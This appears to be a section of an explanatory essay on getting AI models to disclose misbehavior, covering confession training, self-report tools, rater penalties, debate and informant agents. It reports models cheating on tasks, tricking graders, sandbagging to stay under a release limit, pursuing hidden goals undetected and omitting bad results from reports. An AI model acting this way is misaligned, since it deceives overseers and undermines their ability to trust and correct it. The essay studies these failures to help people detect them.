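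OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the best-known attempt to get a model to disclose evidence it might hold back. After the model answers, a system message asks it for a confession that lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts or difficult judgments. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a task can therefore keep the reward it got by cheating and earn more by admitting it.

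OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way. In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the probability that it disobeyed an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4 percent on average. That figure is less reassuring if the model rarely misbehaved. It would have confessed to 91 percent of its misbehavior if it misbehaved half the time, but to only 56 percent if it misbehaved one time in ten.

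An imperfect judge can still give a model reason to confess honestly. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50 percent chance of tricking the grader, so it gets more reward on average by cheating. Even if a false confession would also succeed half the time, the model does better by confessing honestly as long as the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time. The judge can usually do this, because the model can point to exactly what it did. In one experiment, the researchers trained both a model's answers and its confessions against a weak judge. The model learned to trick the judge with its answers, while its confessions became more accurate.

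In the theory's terms, an admission can supply hard evidence that is easy to check, but a denial usually can't. This also helps the evaluator deal with sandbagging, because a model that admits to giving wrong answers on purpose can prove it by giving the right ones. But training doesn't reliably produce a full admission. In one test, the model was told that it wouldn't be released if it scored above 50 percent. In a later training run, clear confessions became more common on most tests but less common on this one. Most of the failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it wanted to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may honestly confess to what people ask about but leave out problems they didn't think to ask about.

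A newer method trains the agent to report its misbehavior as it happens. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, gave agents a reporting tool and about 400 pairs of example runs from 45 simulated workplaces. Whenever an agent in the examples took a step toward a hidden goal, it also called the tool. The table shows how often the trained agents achieved a hidden goal undetected in 15 new environments.

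| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 9% |

Confession training rewards a model for disclosing misbehavior, so the model still chooses whether to disclose. Lee and colleagues instead tried to make disclosure a habit that accompanies misbehavior, without changing what the agent gains by disclosing. Their agents almost never reported themselves when they had done nothing wrong. In the main tests, the agents had instructions to pursue a hidden goal, but the habit also carried over to a scenario in which they misbehaved without instructions.

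Adding a field for problems to the report may not be enough. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) examines a self-report that the model is prompted to write along with its answer. As the title indicates, the self-report matched the prose, so a reader who already had the answer would have learned little from it.

A confession can also be false. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested whether models would confess to four traits that nobody had trained them to have, such as inventing citations. Llama-3.3-70B confessed on 17.5 to 20 percent of the questions, compared with 0 to 2.5 percent for two Qwen models. Confessions therefore need checking too, especially when a model is rewarded for confessing.

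### What a model learns from raters

Much of a model's training depends on scores from people or other models. If these raters never discover what a report left out, they act as naive receivers. Suppose a rater gives 0.5, the average, to any report without a test result. The model then scores higher by leaving out any result below 0.5, and training will reinforce the omission. A rater who never sees the log doesn't get the feedback that made people more skeptical in the laboratory.

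Checking some of the logs doesn't solve the problem on its own. Suppose the rater checks a share *c* of reports with missing results and gives each of these the score it deserves. An agent with a result of 0.2 then gets 0.2 if it discloses, and either 0.2 or 0.5 if it doesn't, so it still loses nothing by hiding. The rater has to take off an extra penalty for the omission, and for hiding never to pay, the penalty must be at least

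*k* = (1 − *c*) / 2*c*.

A penalty of 0.5 is enough if he checks half of these reports, but it has to be 4.5, several times the highest possible score, if he checks one in ten. A rater who knows that the tests were run can instead score a missing result as 0, and the agent will then disclose everything without any checks.

The claim about human raters is an inference, but there is evidence that automated raters can reward confident claims rather than accuracy. Yang and colleagues cite work showing that language models used as judges may rely on confident closing statements. They also describe a model that simulated computer environments and learned to add assurances of success to its output, which raised its scores from a judge model without making its predictions more accurate.

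Bottman and Oblomkov worked out when such training teaches a model to bluff. They showed a model a program and asked whether it was correct. The model could answer "buggy" and give an input that made the program fail, which a computer can check. It could also answer "correct", which testing can't confirm. Suppose an unchecked "correct" pays *b*, a successful counterexample pays *r*, and the model's counterexamples succeed with probability *p*. On a buggy program, trying to find the fault pays *pr* on average and bluffing pays *b* for certain, so honesty should survive when

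*pr* > *b*.

One of the researchers' models started with a *p* of 0.735, so if a counterexample earned a reward of 1, an unchecked "correct" would have to earn less than 0.735. They tested the rule in seven settings, and no training run that satisfied it at the start ended with the model bluffing on nearly everything. Some runs that narrowly failed the rule at the start also avoided this outcome, because the model's counterexamples improved quickly enough to make honesty worthwhile.

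When training rewards only correct answers, how often a model admits failure can vary widely between training runs. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained the same small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles. It solved between 34 and 49 percent of the puzzles, but admitted anywhere from 26 to 90 percent of its failures. Tiny differences in numerical rounding were enough to change the outcome.

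What a user can infer from a model's silence depends on how often the model admits failure. Suppose two models each solve 42 percent of the puzzles and never report failure after a correct answer. If the first admits 26 percent of its failures and the second admits 90 percent, an answer without an admission is wrong about half the time from the first and about one time in eight from the second. A user couldn't tell the two apart by the silence alone, so what he had learned from one version of a model might mislead him about the next.

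Vague but true statements can also persuade users and raters who can only accept or reject the work. Suppose a developer will use a change if he expects at least 70 percent of the tests to pass. Suppose also that every agent with a pass rate of at least 40 percent says only "at least 40 percent passed", and that these agents average 70 percent. The developer accepts, so the agents with better results have no reason to be more precise. He would do better to treat the statement as meaning exactly 40 percent and reject the change, so that agents with results above 70 percent have to show them. This is also an inference, drawn from the earlier results on receivers with few choices.

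### Setting one system against another

A second AI system can reveal evidence that the first one hides, if it has access to that evidence and a reason to show it. AI debate relies on this. Zhang and colleagues note that in several experiments, judges were less accurate when they questioned a single adviser than when they watched a debate, at least when the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. When the advisers were human, many of the judges' errors occurred because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

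A debate can produce the right verdict and still give the judge a selective view of the evidence. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that several sets of true arguments may support the same correct answer, so a debater can choose which to present and how to frame and order them. In their theoretical model, a debater can use this freedom to influence what the judge learns about other matters without reducing its chance of winning. They propose looking for small biases that persist over many rounds, but this takes the judge more work.

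Suppose two AI models debate whether a program passes its tests. The program also sends users' data to an outside company, and both models have evidence of this. Neither needs to mention it to win, so competition between them won't reveal it. The judge would have to ask about the data separately.

A second agent can also act as an informant. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), some agents worked in teams whose other members cheated. Claude Opus mentioned the cheating in at least 90 percent of its final reports and Claude Sonnet in 87 percent, while the other models did so in 0 to 20 percent. Telling agents to expect an auditor made no statistically significant difference.

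The choice of informant affects how much we can infer from its silence. Suppose that half of agents cheat and that informants make no false accusations. If an informant that reports 90 percent of cheating says nothing, the chance that its partner cheated is 9 percent. If an informant that reports only 10 percent says nothing, the chance is 47 percent, barely below the original 50 percent. Two models with the same aims might also hide the same things.

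### Honest ignorance and invented answers

A developer who treats every missing result as bad news may punish an agent that doesn't know the result, and may push it to invent an answer. The first concern is justified because assuming the worst is accurate only when the developer is nearly certain that the agent has the result.

An agent with no test results gains by inventing them only if the questioner gives an unsupported "all tests pass" more credit than silence. The questioner should therefore treat a claim without a log exactly as he would treat a missing claim. An agent that ran no tests can still say so, and the questioner can confirm it from a list of the commands the agent ran.

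For questions that have no log, trainers must decide how much to reward "I don't know". Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0 and "I don't know" gets *b*. The model's best policy is then to answer whenever its chance of being right is above *b*. If *b* is 0, it should always guess, which encourages invented answers. If *b* is 0.5, it should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

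Rewarding "I don't know" too highly creates the opposite problem. The model that Bottman and Oblomkov trained on school mathematics was right about 70 percent of the time when it answered. If the reward for "I don't know" is above about 0.7, it exceeds the average reward for attempting an answer, and training can lead the model to say "I don't know" even when it could solve the problem. Nobody can check "I don't know" directly, so Bottman and Oblomkov count it as a bluff, like any other unchecked verdict.

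Rewarding models for finding faults also has a limit. When trying to find a bug earned three times as much reward on average as saying "correct", both of their code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. A developer who rewards only bad news may therefore get false reports of faults, and needs to check how often a model reports faults in work that has none, as well as how often it misses real ones.

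### How to question the system in practice

Most of the preparation comes before the agent starts work. The developer should have software outside the agent's control record each command, its output and the version of the code it ran on. He can also give the agent a form with a line for each test he cares about, and ask it to enter a result, "not run", "don't know" or "can't discuss" on each line. An empty line is easy to notice, and an agent that has a result must make a false statement to hide it. If some subjects are confidential, he should know which ones, and the agent should refuse to discuss them whatever the facts are.

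When the report arrives, he should start with the claims of success and check some of his own choosing against the record. He should give a claim without evidence no more credit than if it had been left out. If the records show that the tests ran and he still has no result, he can assume the worst. If he can't tell whether they ran, he should lower his estimate according to how likely it is that they did, and ask for the record before he decides.

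He should then ask separately about faults and shortcuts. He should penalize the agent for an admitted one no more than the fault itself deserves, but add a penalty if the agent leaves out one that the record shows. If he suspects that the model prefers a particular answer, he can ask again in a new conversation with the interests reversed. He shouldn't treat a poor score on a dangerous capability as proof that the system lacks it.

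Finally, he should use tasks whose results he already has to measure how often the model admits failures, and repeat the test whenever the model changes. Without that rate, he can't tell how strongly a report of no failures suggests that there were none.
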